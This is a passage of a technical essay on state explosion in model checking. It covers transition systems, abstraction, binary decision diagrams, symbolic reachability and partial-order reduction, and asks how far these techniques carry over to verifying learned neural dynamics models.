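# Classical techniques against state explosion in model checking and how far they carry over to learned neural dynamics models

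## Transition systems, state explosion and neural dynamics models

Model checking is an automatic method for proving that a system never does something forbidden, or for producing a run in which it does. An engineer describes the system and the property to check in a formal language, and a program examines every state the system can reach. Clarke and Emerson developed the method in the early 1980s, and Queille and Sifakis developed it independently (Clarke and Lerda, *Model Checking*, 2007). Its greatest success has been in hardware. Soon after Intel recalled many Pentium processors over a design bug, researchers showed that formal verification could have caught the bug, and many chip companies adopted the method.

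The main obstacle in model checking has always been the number of states. Most of the field's history consists of finding ways around it, which worked because circuits and programs are quite regular. Researchers have recently begun to check systems in which a trained neural network computes the next state, and these systems may lack that regularity.

### A counter with eight states

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a transition relation T(s, s') that holds when s' can follow s in one step. Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) adds labels for actions and for facts about states, but the definition without labels is enough for most purposes.

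A three-bit counter that holds a number from 0 to 7 and starts at 0 is a simple transition system. At each step a user either waits, which changes nothing, or advances, which adds 2 modulo 8, so 6 advances to 0. The system has eight states and one initial state, and T(s, s') holds when s' = s or s' = s + 2 modulo 8. Each state has two possible successors, and the relation does not assign them probabilities, so a proof has to cover both.

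A state is reachable if some run from an initial state leads to it. Here the reachable states are 0, 2, 4 and 6. A safety property is a claim that no reachable state is bad. If 7 is the bad state, the counter is safe.

The textbook defines safety more broadly. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite "bad prefix", a beginning that no continuation can repair. For a traffic light, "yellow must come immediately before red" is a safety property in this sense, although no single colour is bad. A checker can handle it by adding one bit to the state to record whether the previous light was yellow, and treating red with that bit at zero as a bad state.

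The simplest way to check safety is explicit-state checking, which generates all reachable states and checks that each one satisfies the property (Tripakis, 2019). On the counter, the search goes from 0 to 2, then to 4, to 6 and back to 0, which is already in its table of visited states, so it stops. It has expanded each of the four states and followed each of the eight transitions once. Running time is therefore proportional to the number of reachable states plus the number of transitions between them, and memory to the number of states. If the search reaches a bad state, the path to it is a counterexample that an engineer can replay.

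A proof can also avoid listing states. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial states, contains no bad state, and has no transition leading out of it. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* uses the traditional names for the two main checks, initiation (the initial states lie in the set) and consecution (every step from inside the set ends inside it). "The counter is not at 7" is true of every reachable state but fails consecution, because 5 satisfies it and one advance from 5 gives 7. It fails even though 5 is unreachable, because consecution concerns a single step and not the history before it. The stronger claim "the counter is even" is easier to prove because it passes both checks, and it also excludes 7.

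If the counter has n bits and the bad state is the one with every bit at 1, the number of reachable states grows to 2^(n−1), but the invariant is still "the lowest bit is 0". Bradley's own example has infinitely many states, so a search through them would never finish. Two variables x and y start at 1, and each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x. The claim y ≥ 1 fails consecution at x = −1, y = 1, but y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0 together are inductive, which proves the claim.

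However, a person or an algorithm has to find the invariant. If the step replaces x by x + y instead, neither inequality is inductive on its own, but their conjunction is.

### State explosion

An algorithm that scales linearly with the number of states can still be impractical, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes. Each state of the system records one local state for each process, so a system of n processes with m local states each can have up to m^n states. Ten processes with ten local states each give ten billion combinations, and twenty give 10^20. This is an upper limit because processes that wait for one another never enter some of the combinations.

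State explosion can occur even without concurrency. An n-bit counter that adds 1 at each step runs through all 2^n values. At 40 bits, storing the visited states at five bytes each takes about 5.5 terabytes. At 64 bits, a search that handles a billion states per second would take more than 580 years.

Real designs can be much larger than this. *Principles of Model Checking* cites a model of the IEEE Futurebus+ standard with more than 10^30 states, in which Clarke and colleagues found errors that led to a substantial revision of the protocol. It also cites a train model by Staunstrup and colleagues with 1,421 state machines and 10^476 states. Each machine has little more than two states on average, so the explosion comes almost entirely from the number of machines. A search that visits states one at a time could not have covered either model.

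### Abstraction and what it preserves

An abstraction is a simpler system that allows every behaviour of the original and perhaps more. A common way to build one is to sort the states into groups and treat each group as a single abstract state, with a transition from group A to group B whenever some state in A has a transition to some state in B. The counter's states, for example, can be sorted into even and odd. Even states lead only to even states, and odd states only to odd ones. The counter starts in the even group and 7 is in the odd one, so these two abstract states are enough to prove that the counter never reaches 7.

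A preservation theorem justifies this. If a universal property, meaning a claim about all runs, holds of the abstraction, it also holds of the original. For safety, the textbook proves that every safety property of one system carries over to another exactly when every finite run of the second, described by its labels, is also a finite run of the first. The direction needed here follows because any run of the original that reached a bad state would also be a run of the abstraction, so the abstraction would be unsafe too. Claims that some run exists do not carry over, because the abstraction may have runs that the original lacks.

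Those extra runs can violate a property that the original system satisfies. If the counter's states are instead grouped into low (0 to 3) and high (4 to 7), the low group leads to the high group, because 2 advances to 4, and the high group contains 7. A model checker would therefore report a violation that the counter cannot produce, called a spurious counterexample. The remedy is to split a group and check again, a loop that counterexample-guided refinement automates. A proof on the abstraction also holds for the original system, but a violation must be tested against the original.

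### A network in place of the rules

So far, the transition relation has come from a hand-written rule. Many physical systems have no usable rule because the physics is complicated or some components are black boxes (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022, *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*). A neural dynamics model, also known as a learned world model, can be used instead. It is a network f, trained on recorded steps, that predicts the next state from the current state and action: s' = f(s, a). The counter has the same form, with f(s, a) = (s + a) mod 8 and a equal to 0 or 2. A trained network therefore also defines a transition system, in which T(s, s') holds when s' = f(s, a) for some permitted action a.

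The states of a neural dynamics model are usually vectors of real numbers. Rounding them to machine precision still leaves too many to enumerate, since ten 32-bit variables have 2^320 combinations, about 10^96.

One way to give such a model to a model checker is to divide its state space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as an abstract state. Adams and colleagues did this for models with random noise added to the prediction and a separate network for each action. For each cell, they computed linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below, and used these to compute the lowest and highest probability of landing in every other cell. They began with a coarse grid and split only the cells that contributed most to the uncertainty. A two-dimensional system needed 1,500 abstract states and about 65 seconds. A three-dimensional car model needed 36 minutes and about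 10,000 states, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid at the finest resolution would have had. A five-dimensional system, whose networks had five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, needed about 15,000 states and two hours.

These results are useful, but the number of states is again m^n, where m is now the number of cells per axis and n is the number of dimensions. Ten cells per axis give 100,000 cells in five dimensions and ten billion in ten. The grid also makes the dynamics less precise. In the grid construction of *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023), one cell and one input can have several successor cells. Some learned models already represent each state as a short string of bits. These strings can serve as states without a grid, though n bits still allow 2^n strings.

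The other way is to keep the states as they are and write the network as the formula T(s, s'). *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (Say and Sanner, 2018) does this for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Each unit in such a network counts the inputs that agree with its weights and compares the count with a fixed threshold, and Boolean clauses can express counting. Say and Sanner made one copy of the network for each time step, connected each copy's output to the next one's input, and gave the chain to a solver.

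Their purpose was planning. In their example domain, a player in a maze has to fetch a key and reach a door while being chased by an enemy, whose rule of movement the network must learn from data. A plan is a run that ends in a goal state, so the same formula searches for a safety violation if the goal state is replaced with a bad state.

Describing networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), requires formulas with arithmetic, and each unit adds a choice between two linear cases. States no longer have to be listed, but 500 units have up to 2^500 on-off patterns. The method is useful only if the solver can discard most of these patterns without trying them.

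### Dynamics models and controllers

Most published verification of networks in a loop concerns neural controllers, as the survey of earlier work by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* reflects. A neural controller u is a trained network that chooses the action, while equations written by hand describe the environment. Without disturbances and with perfect sensors, one step of the loop in their formulation is

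s' = s + (F(s) + B u(s)) δ

where F describes how the state changes by itself, B how the action affects it, and δ is the length of the step. The network sits inside the transition relation, just as a dynamics model does, and a formula for k steps contains k copies of it in either case. Much of the machinery for controllers therefore applies to dynamics models too.

However, a proof about a neural controller depends on different assumptions from a proof about a neural dynamics model. The controller in the formula is the same network that will run in the car or aircraft, so the main doubt is whether the hand-written equations around it are accurate. A dynamics model is itself a conjecture about the environment, so the doubt extends to the network. It must also output the whole next state, while a controller outputs only an action, often one or two numbers.

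The term "world model" does not always refer to a dynamics model. Akinwande and colleagues verify controllers that act on camera images, and they train what they call a world model to render the image that belongs to a given state. This network stands in for the camera, and the motion still comes from equations.

### Two meanings of "neural abstraction"

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) trained a neural network N to imitate known differential equations, ẋ = f(x), that are hard to verify directly. An SMT solver, a program that decides formulas containing arithmetic, then searched the region of interest for a point where N and f differ by more than a bound ε. If it found one, that point and others near it were added to the training data and N was trained again. If it proved that none exists, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of ẋ = N(x)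 + d, where d is any disturbance of size at most ε. So if the network with its disturbance is safe, the original equations are safe too. As with any abstraction, the original may be safe even when the network with its disturbance is not.

In that work, the network is an abstraction of the equations. Adams and colleagues instead started with a network and used a grid of cells as its abstraction. People may call both "neural abstraction", but the term is best kept for a network with a proved error bound. A grid laid over a network is better described as an abstraction of a neural dynamics model.

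Proving the bound takes the most computation. According to *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), SMT solvers require so much computation that they severely limit the size of network one can certify. The paper replaces them with Taylor approximations and linear bounds that take less computation. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) instead varies the network, from piecewise constant functions to fully nonlinear ones.

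### What a proof about a learned model covers

Abate and colleagues could prove an error bound because they had the equations to compare the network with. Those equations are not available for a model trained on measurements. If one could show that the real next state lies within ε of f(s, a) for every state and action in the relevant region, then the model plus a disturbance of size ε would be an abstraction of the real system, and the preservation theorem would apply. Without such a bound, verification results apply only to the network.

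A low average error does not guarantee that a property proved for the network also holds for the real system. Suppose the real counter has a fault that makes it advance from 6 to 7 instead of 0, but the trained network predicts 0. The network is right on fifteen of the sixteen combinations of state and action, and "the counter is even" is an inductive invariant of the network, but the real counter reaches the bad state in four steps.

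Model checking has always verified a model rather than the actual system, so its result is only as good as the model. The textbook lists this among the method's weaknesses. Learning the model widens the gap between model and system. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) identifies this gap as what limits learned world models and proposes writing the dynamics as a program instead. By its own account, this moves the error to the specification and to perception more than it removes it.

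The error also tends to be worst where data are thin. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the agent estimate the model's error locally as it gathers data, and that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda, not yet a working system, and an error estimate from samples gives only statistical confidence, not the certainty of a proved bound.

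Even with a bound, the number of states remains a problem. Engineers build circuits and protocols from parts that seldom interact, or from many copies of one part, and the result often satisfies a short invariant such as "the lowest bit is 0". Ordinary training optimises a network for accurate prediction, not for these properties, and in a fully connected network every output can depend on every input. We therefore need to ask what structure each classical technique uses and whether a trained network has it.

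## 1981–1992: from lists of states to binary decision diagrams

The first model checkers stored a system as a graph of its states. Clarke and Emerson's program took a description of a concurrent system and a property written as a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". It built the complete graph and labelled each state with the parts of the formula that held there, repeating the labelling until nothing changed. Queille and Sifakis used essentially the same method with a slightly weaker logic. According to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking: Algorithmic Verification and Debugging*, the running time of Clarke and Emerson's algorithm grew with the length of the formula and the square of the size of the graph, and a later version made it linear in the size of the graph.

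These programs found mistakes that people had missed. McMillan's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several users may have a shared resource. Bochmann had verified the arbiter by hand but had neglected gate delays, and the design still contained a bug. Model checkers found bugs in this and several other small but subtle circuits.

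The circuits had to be small because the graph had to fit in memory. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis put the limit of explicit-state checking at about a million states, about as many as twenty bits can represent.

In the autumn of 1987 McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could store a formula describing the graph instead of the graph itself. This required a representation of formulas that a program could compute with quickly. Randal Bryant, also at Carnegie Mellon, had published one in 1986, the ordered binary decision diagram. Others had similar ideas at about the same time. The journal paper *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) mentions two groups that had published methods based on these diagrams in 1989, one for comparing two machines and one for checking synchronous circuits.

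### From a decision tree to a diagram

If n bits describe a state, a Boolean formula over those bits describes the set of states that make it true. For the counter that advances by 2, the short formula "the lowest bit is 0" describes all the reachable states, however many bits the counter has. Union, intersection and complement become "or", "and" and "not" on formulas.

A formula can also represent the transition relation T(s, s'), with one set of variables for the current state and a second, primed set for the next state.

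A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a formula as a graph. The construction begins with the Shannon expansion, which splits a function f on one of its variables x:

f = (¬x ∧ f[x=0]) ∨ (x ∧ f[x=1])

Here f[x=0] is f with x set to 0. Repeating the split for every variable, always in the same order, gives a decision tree. Each node tests one variable and has one branch for 0 and one for 1, and each leaf holds the value of the function. The tree is no smaller than a truth table, since n variables give 2^n leaves.

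Two rules shrink it:

1. If two subtrees are identical, keep one copy and point both incoming branches to it.
2. If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node, because its variable makes no difference there.

McMillan works through the function (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) with the variables in alphabetical order. The tree has 15 decision nodes and 16 leaves. Whenever a and b are not both 1, the result depends only on c ∧ d, so three of the four subtrees below b are identical and the first rule merges them. When a is 0, both values of b now lead to this shared subtree, so the second rule removes that test of b. When a and b are both 1, the result is 1 whatever c and d are, so the fourth subtree shrinks to a leaf. The finished diagram has four decision nodes, one per variable, and two leaves.

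Bryant proved that, for a fixed order of variables, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced BDD. McMillan's version of the proof uses induction on the number of variables. Suppose two reduced diagrams represent the same function. If both test the same variable first, their 0-branches represent the same function and so do their 1-branches, so by induction the branches are identical and the diagrams are too. If one first tests a variable x that comes earlier in the order than any variable in the other, the function cannot depend on x. Both branches of the x node would represent the same function and be identical, so the second rule would have removed the node.

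Because each formula has a unique diagram, a program that stores every diagram only once can tell very quickly whether two formulas are equivalent, by checking whether their diagrams start at the same node. The diagram of a formula that can never be true is the leaf 0. Deciding whether a formula can be true is a hard problem (it is NP-complete), so the difficulty must lie in constructing the diagram, which is sometimes too large to build.

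### Computing with diagrams

Bryant's algorithm Apply combines two diagrams with any operation on two truth values. To compute f ∧ g, it takes the first variable x that either diagram tests and splits the problem in two:

(f ∧ g)[x=0] = f[x=0] ∧ g[x=0]

(f ∧ g)[x=1] = f[x=1] ∧ g[x=1]

It solves both parts the same way until it reaches leaves, where it looks up the answer in the truth table for "and". It then joins the two results under a node for x, or returns one of them if they are equal.

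Each subproblem is a pair of nodes, one from each diagram. Apply keeps a table of the pairs it has already solved, because the number of subproblems could otherwise double with every variable. It therefore solves at most |f| · |g| subproblems, where |f| and |g| are the numbers of nodes in the two diagrams. This bound is tight, because for some pairs of functions the result has |f| · |g| nodes. A single operation is therefore fast if both diagrams are small, but a long series of operations can multiply the sizes repeatedly.

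Reachability also requires existential quantification. The formula ∃x f means "f is true for at least one value of x", so it equals f[x=0] ∨ f[x=1]. A program can compute it with two restrictions and one call to Apply.

### The order of the variables

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. A standard example is a comparator, which checks whether two n-bit numbers a and b are equal.

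If the order interleaves the bits of the two numbers (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …), the diagram compares one pair of bits at a time. Each pair needs one node for the bit of a and two for the bit of b, one for each value of the bit of a. Any mismatch leads directly to the leaf 0. With the two leaves, the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes.

If all of a comes before all of b, the diagram needs a separate b₁ node for every possible value of a. The tests of a form a complete tree of 2^n − 1 nodes. The tests of b start with 2^n nodes at b₁, and the number halves with each further bit, which adds 2^(n+1) − 2 nodes in all. With the two leaves, the total is 3·2^n − 1. The two orders give 26 and 767 nodes for 8-bit numbers, and 98 and almost 12.9 billion for 32-bit numbers.

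Nearly every transition relation contains comparators. In the counter, the action "wait" means s' = s, which tests whether the current and next states are equal. A checker that put all current-state variables before all next-state variables would therefore need an exponentially large diagram to express that nothing changes. Interleaving the two sets of variables avoids this.

As the comparator illustrates, the size of a BDD depends on how much information about the earlier variables still matters at each point in the variable order. If we cut the order at any point, each setting of the variables before the cut leaves some function of the remaining variables, and the BDD needs a different node for each different function. Few nodes are needed if the earlier variables can affect the rest in only a few ways, but if k bits of information about them still matter, there are 2^k different functions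 and at least 2^k nodes.

Functions that depend only on how many inputs are 1 have small diagrams. At each point in the variable order, the diagram only has to record how many 1s have been read so far, which takes about log₂ n bits for n inputs. Bryant showed that the diagram for such a function has at most on the order of n² nodes, whatever the variable order. This bound also matters for the counting units of binarized networks.

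McMillan turned the rule into a theorem about circuits. Arrange the gates and inputs of a circuit in a line, and suppose that at most w wires carry signals forward across any cut and at most r wires carry signals backward. Then some BDD for the circuit's output has at most

n · 2^(w·2^r)

nodes, where n is the number of inputs. If no wires run backward, the part before the cut can send at most 2^w different combinations of signals forward, which gives n · 2^w. This case was already known from work by Berman in 1989. With backward wires, the signals sent forward can depend on the 2^r possible signals coming back, so one has to count functions instead of signals, and there are 2^(w·2^r) of those.

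For a circuit with memory, the theorem also bounds the size of the BDD for the transition relation. Checking that every new bit has its correct value adds only one forward wire, which carries whether all the bits checked so far are correct. If the number of wires across each cut stays fixed as the circuit grows, this BDD grows only linearly. McMillan also proved a polynomial bound for circuits whose gates form a tree with few wires along each branch.

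These are upper bounds, so a circuit with many wires across a cut may still have a small diagram if the wires carry little independent information. The theorem also does not help find the right variable order, a task Clarke calls quite difficult in the Turing lecture.

### Searching whole sets of states

An explicit-state search takes one state from a list and generates its successors. A symbolic search does this for a whole set at once. If R(s) describes the states found so far, the formula for their successors, called the image of R, is

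∃s (R(s) ∧ T(s, s'))

A state s' satisfies this formula if some state s is in R and has a transition to s'. The checker computes the image with BDD operations, renames the primed variables to unprimed ones, and adds the result to R with an "or". It repeats this until R stops changing, which it can detect with a single comparison because BDDs are unique. R is then the set of all reachable states, called a fixed point. The system is safe if the intersection of R with the bad states is the leaf 0.

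Let b₂, b₁ and b₀ be the bits of the three-bit counter, from highest to lowest. The decision diagrams test them in that order. The search goes as follows.

| Round | States in R | Formula | Decision nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ¬b₂ ∧ ¬b₁ ∧ ¬b₀ | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | ¬b₂ ∧ ¬b₀ | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | ¬b₀ ∧ ¬(b₂ ∧ b₁) | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | ¬b₀ | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | ¬b₀ | 1 |

The largest set has the smallest BDD, so the number of states in a set is a poor guide to the size of its BDD. The BDDs partway through a search can also be larger than the final one, and the checker has to store them.

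BDDs reduce the work of handling many states at the same distance from the start, but they do not shorten a long path. Each round extends the search by one step, and the n-bit counter needs 2^(n−1) − 1 steps to reach its last new state. With 64 bits, the search would take about 9 × 10^18 rounds, even though every diagram in it would be small.

Burch and colleagues describe a remedy called iterative squaring. The checker doubles the number of steps each round, computing which states can reach which others in two steps, then four, then eight, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the distance. But the diagrams then have to relate pairs of distant states, and these diagrams are often too large to be practical.

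Computing the image can also take a lot of time and memory. The formula R(s) ∧ T(s, s') has 2n variables, for the current and next states, and its diagram can be much larger than that of the image, which has only n. McMillan therefore combined conjunction and existential quantification in one algorithm, AndExists, which removes each current-state variable as soon as it has solved the subproblems below it. This saves a lot of space in practice. McMillan also showed that no algorithm can compute such quantifications in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

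### The pipeline experiment

The first paper on the method was *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990). Its example was a simple synchronous pipeline, and the 1992 version reports the measurements in detail.

The circuit is the core of a small processor. It reads two numbers from a register file, combines them in an arithmetic unit, and writes the result to a third register. These three operations are separate stages, so the circuit can start a new instruction before finishing the previous one. A bypass path lets an instruction use the previous instruction's result before it reaches the register file. A "stall" signal indicates that no instruction is available in a given cycle.

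The pipeline had four registers, whose width Burch and colleagues varied from 1 to 12 bits. They tested three arithmetic units: one that computed only exclusive-or, one that only added, and one that did both. The model included the control logic and every bit of the registers and the pipeline.

The specification for the exclusive-or version had two parts. The first required the destination register to receive the exclusive-or of the two source registers if the circuit was not stalled. The second required all other registers to keep their values, and every register to do so in a stall. Because of the pipeline, the operands are the register values two cycles after the instruction arrives, and the result appears one cycle later. The published timings are for the first part.

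The 12-bit pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states, so a program that visited a billion of them per second would need almost five trillion years to visit them all. For the 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline, the BDD of the transition relation had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation.

The growth rates are more informative than these totals. As the registers became wider, the number of states grew exponentially, but the BDD for the transition relation grew only linearly and the checking time grew polynomially.

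Burch and colleagues traced this to the variable order. They grouped the variables by bit position, with bit 1 of every register and pipeline stage first, then bit 2 of each, and so on. Only the control bits and the adder's carry bit have to pass from one group to the next, and their number is the same for a 1-bit and a 12-bit pipeline. A wider register therefore adds more groups without making the BDD wider at any point in the order.

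Adding an exclusive-or instruction to the addition-only pipeline roughly doubled the number of nodes in the diagram. In general, the diagram grew linearly with the number of instructions. But the paper warned that a multiplier or a barrel shifter, which shifts a number by a variable number of places, would quickly make the diagram unmanageable. This is because the amount of information passing between bit positions in these circuits is not constant.

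The experiment thus covered a design that suited BDDs very well. Burch and colleagues stated that the method is heuristic and does not improve the worst case. They also noted that it has an advantage over partial-order methods on synchronous circuits. Partial-order methods avoid exploring equivalent orders of independent steps, but all parts of a synchronous circuit move together, so there are no such orders to skip.

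### Arbiters, rings and a cache protocol

In his thesis, McMillan tested the method on designs with many copies of one cell. The first was a bus arbiter, in which a token circulates around a ring of cells and guarantees each client a turn. The number of reachable states grew exponentially with the number of cells, but the transition relation grew linearly and the total time roughly quadratically.

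In the first attempt to verify that every persistent request eventually succeeds, the time to check one cell doubled with each cell added. The checker worked backward from the property through all conceivable states, including ones with several tokens in the ring. Among those states, checking the property required comparing one row of bits with a rotated copy of another, and no variable order gives a small BDD for every rotation. The ring never actually holds more than one token. When McMillan computed the reachable states first and confined the check to them, the exponential growth disappeared. He concluded that circuits tend to be well behaved only in the part of the state space they can reach.

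The second design was a ring without a common clock, in which a token ensures that only one user at a time has access to a resource. The number of reachable states rose about tenfold with each added cell. The time grew with the cube of the number of cells when McMillan let any number of gates switch in the same step, and with the fourth power when he let only one switch.

The difference comes from how much information crosses a cut in the variable order. Suppose n independent components each start at 0 and can switch to 1. If any number may switch in the same step, every combination is reachable after one step, and the formula for the set is "true". If only one may switch per step, the states reachable after k steps are those with at most k ones. The diagram then has to track the number of ones, which makes its size quadratic even though the components are independent.

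The largest application was the cache consistency protocol of a commercial multiprocessor from Encore Computer Corporation. Such a protocol keeps processors from using outdated values when they have their own copies of the same data. The checker found subtle errors that arose only after complex sequences of events that random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce.

### Where the diagrams must be large

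For some functions, no variable order keeps the BDD small. Bryant proved in 1991 that multiplication is one of them. The BDD for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n under every variable order.

To prove such a bound, one shows that for every variable order, part of the input can be fixed so that at least cn bits of information, for some constant c > 0, must cross the middle of the order. The diagram then needs at least 2^(cn) nodes. Shifting a number shows why no single order suits all cases. An order that places each input bit next to the output bit it affects works for one shift distance but separates many of these pairs at other distances. Multiplying by 2^j shifts a number by j places, so a multiplier has to perform all of these shifts and also add shifted copies.

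This limit applies to the multiplication function itself, so redesigning the circuit does not help. Multiplying serially, one bit per clock cycle, does not help either. Each step is then simple and the transition relation has a small BDD, but the set of reachable states has to relate the inputs to the product, so its BDD is large.

McMillan gives an even simpler example. A circuit reads a binary number, keeps one copy, and rotates the original by one place per step. Neighbouring bits exchange very little information in a step, so the theorem about wires guarantees a small BDD for the transition relation T. The reachable states are all pairs in which one number is a rotation of the other, and no variable order gives a small BDD for that set. The sets that the search builds from T must have small BDDs too, and the structure of the circuit alone cannot guarantee that they will.

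### Partitioned transition relations and 10^120 states

The transition relation was often the largest diagram in the whole computation. Burch, Clarke and Long proposed in 1991 to keep it in pieces. In a synchronous circuit, each bit of the next state has its own rule, and T is the conjunction of all these rules:

T(s, s') = T₁(s, s') ∧ T₂(s, s') ∧ … ∧ Tₙ(s, s')

Here Tᵢ requires the i-th bit of s' to have its correct value. Each Tᵢ usually depends on only some of the current-state bits and has a small diagram, but the diagram for their conjunction may be very large.

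The difficulty lies in the image computation. One cannot compute an image for each Tᵢ separately and then intersect the results, because the same current state s has to satisfy all the rules together. But a quantifier can move past any rule that does not mention its variable. Suppose the current state consists of two groups of variables, x and y, and only T₁ depends on x. Then

∃y ∃x (R ∧ T₁ ∧ T₂) = ∃y (T₂ ∧ ∃x (R ∧ T₁))

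The checker first combines R with T₁, removes x, and then combines the result with T₂. It never builds a diagram for the full transition relation, and the intermediate results contain fewer variables. The savings depend on the order in which the checker processes the rules. The documentation of NuSMV, a later symbolic model checker, describes the aim as finding an order that moves the quantifiers as far inside the formula as possible. Processing the rules separately usually takes longer than using a single diagram.

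In a circuit where only one component changes state at a time, T is a disjunction of the components' rules, which makes partitioning easier. The successors of R are the union of the successors under each rule, so the checker can compute each rule's image separately.

*Symbolic Model Checking for Sequential-Circuit Verification* (1994) reports using partitioned relations to verify a pipeline with approximately 5 × 10^120 states, about the number of possible settings of 401 independent bits. Like the circuit in the earlier experiment, this was a synchronous pipeline with data path logic, whose row of nearly identical bit positions suited the method well. The paper attributes the result to the regularity of such circuits. The result therefore shows how far the method can go on regular designs, but the method could still fail on a less regular system with far fewer states.

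### Diagram size as the new limit

Chan, Anderson and their colleagues at the University of Washington tested how well symbolic model checking carried over from hardware to software requirements. They applied it to the requirements of TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and to a model of the electrical power distribution system on Boeing aircraft. Both specifications were written as hierarchies of interacting state machines.

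Chan, Anderson and colleagues concluded in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements* that the obstacle was now the size of the BDDs, which depends on the structure of the system, rather than the number of reachable states. Researchers had put considerable effort into keeping BDDs small for typical circuits, but Chan and colleagues found that a new domain may need different techniques and heuristics, and much of their work went into developing them.

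An estimate of the number of reachable states is enough to predict whether an explicit-state search will finish. For a symbolic search, one has to know whether there is a variable order in which little information crosses any cut between earlier and later variables, both in the transition relation and in every set the search builds. Hardware designers often get such an order from the circuit's layout, but a fully connected neural network has no obvious one.

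## 1989–2006: skipping equivalent orderings and equivalent states

BDDs worked best on synchronous hardware, where a clock updates every part at once. Concurrent programs and communication protocols are usually asynchronous, meaning each process runs at its own pace. A model checker represents this by letting one process move at a time, in every possible order. Much of the resulting state space is redundant. Two processes that work on separate data reach the same result whichever goes first, and ten copies of one process behave the same way however they are numbered.

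Partial-order reduction avoids exploring many orders of the same steps, and symmetry reduction avoids exploring many numberings of the same processes. Researchers developed both from 1989 to the mid-1990s, mainly for explicit-state checkers.

### Steps that commute

Partial-order reduction needs a transition relation made up of separate actions, such as "process 3 sends a message". An action α is enabled in state s if it can occur there, and α(s) is the state it leads to. T(s, s') holds when some action enabled in s leads to s'.

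Kurshan, Levin and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Software and Hardware Verification Techniques*, call α and β independent if two things hold in every state s where both are enabled:

- α leaves β enabled, and β leaves α enabled.
- Both orders lead to the same state: α(β(s)) = β(α(s)).

Adding 1 to x and adding 1 to y are independent. So are adding 1 to x and adding 2 to x, although both change the same variable. Adding 1 to x and doubling x are dependent, because starting from x = 3, adding first gives 8 and doubling first gives 7. Two attempts to take the same lock are also dependent, because whichever succeeds disables the other.

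Testing this definition in every state could take as long as the search it is meant to shorten. Tools therefore check the program text for simple sufficient conditions, such as two actions of different processes sharing no variable. If the check is inconclusive, the tool treats the actions as dependent, which gives up some reduction but cannot cause a wrong answer.

The possible saving can be calculated for n independent processes that each take a single step. Each process has either moved or not, so there are 2^n states, and the steps can occur in n! orders. All orders end in the same state, and each passes through only n + 1 states. With twenty processes, there are 1,048,576 states and about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but a single order passes through 21 states.

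However, a checker that explores only one order can miss an error. Suppose the bad state is one in which process 1 has moved and process 2 has not. An order in which process 2 moves first never reaches that state. The checker must therefore consider the property as well as the actions when it decides what to skip.

### Choosing a few actions in each state

A checker has to leave out redundant paths during the search, because the full state graph does not fit in memory. In each state s, it explores only a subset of the enabled actions, called the ample set. It has to choose this set using only the current state, the program text and the path so far, even though whether the choice is safe depends on what other processes may do later.

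Kurshan and colleagues list four conditions, known as C0 to C3, that make the choice safe.

**C0: the ample set is empty only if no action is enabled.** Otherwise the search could stop in a state that has successors and miss everything after it.

**C1: in every run of the full system from s, no action that depends on a member of the ample set occurs before some member of the ample set has occurred.** This prevents the search from committing to an action while another process could still enable an alternative. Suppose process P is waiting for a message on either of two channels, A and B. A holds a message and B is empty, so P can only receive from A, and that action is independent of everything the other processes can do at that moment. But another process may send a message on B before P acts, and P could then receive that message instead. A search that explored only the receipt from A would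 miss every such run.

If C1 holds, any run from s can be turned into one that starts with an ample action. If the run contains an ample action, let α be the first. Every step before α is independent of it, so α can swap places with each of them in turn until it comes first, and the run still reaches the same state. If the run contains no ample action, any ample action is independent of all its steps and can be added in front of them. In both cases, the search can skip the original run because it explores one that can stand in for it.

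C1 refers to all future runs of the full system, so checkers rely on rules that imply it. For example, if a process can perform only one action at its current point in its program, and that action is purely local, the action can form an ample set by itself. According to *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (2009), these rules do not always give the best possible reduction.

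**C2: if the search skips any enabled action, all the ample actions must be invisible.** An action is invisible if it never changes the truth of a fact that the property mentions. This condition prevents the error in the example with processes 1 and 2, whose steps are both visible. The search can first take the invisible steps of the other n − 2 processes in a fixed order. When only processes 1 and 2 remain, it has to explore both orders of their steps, and it finds the bad state. It visits n + 2 states, or 22 for twenty processes.

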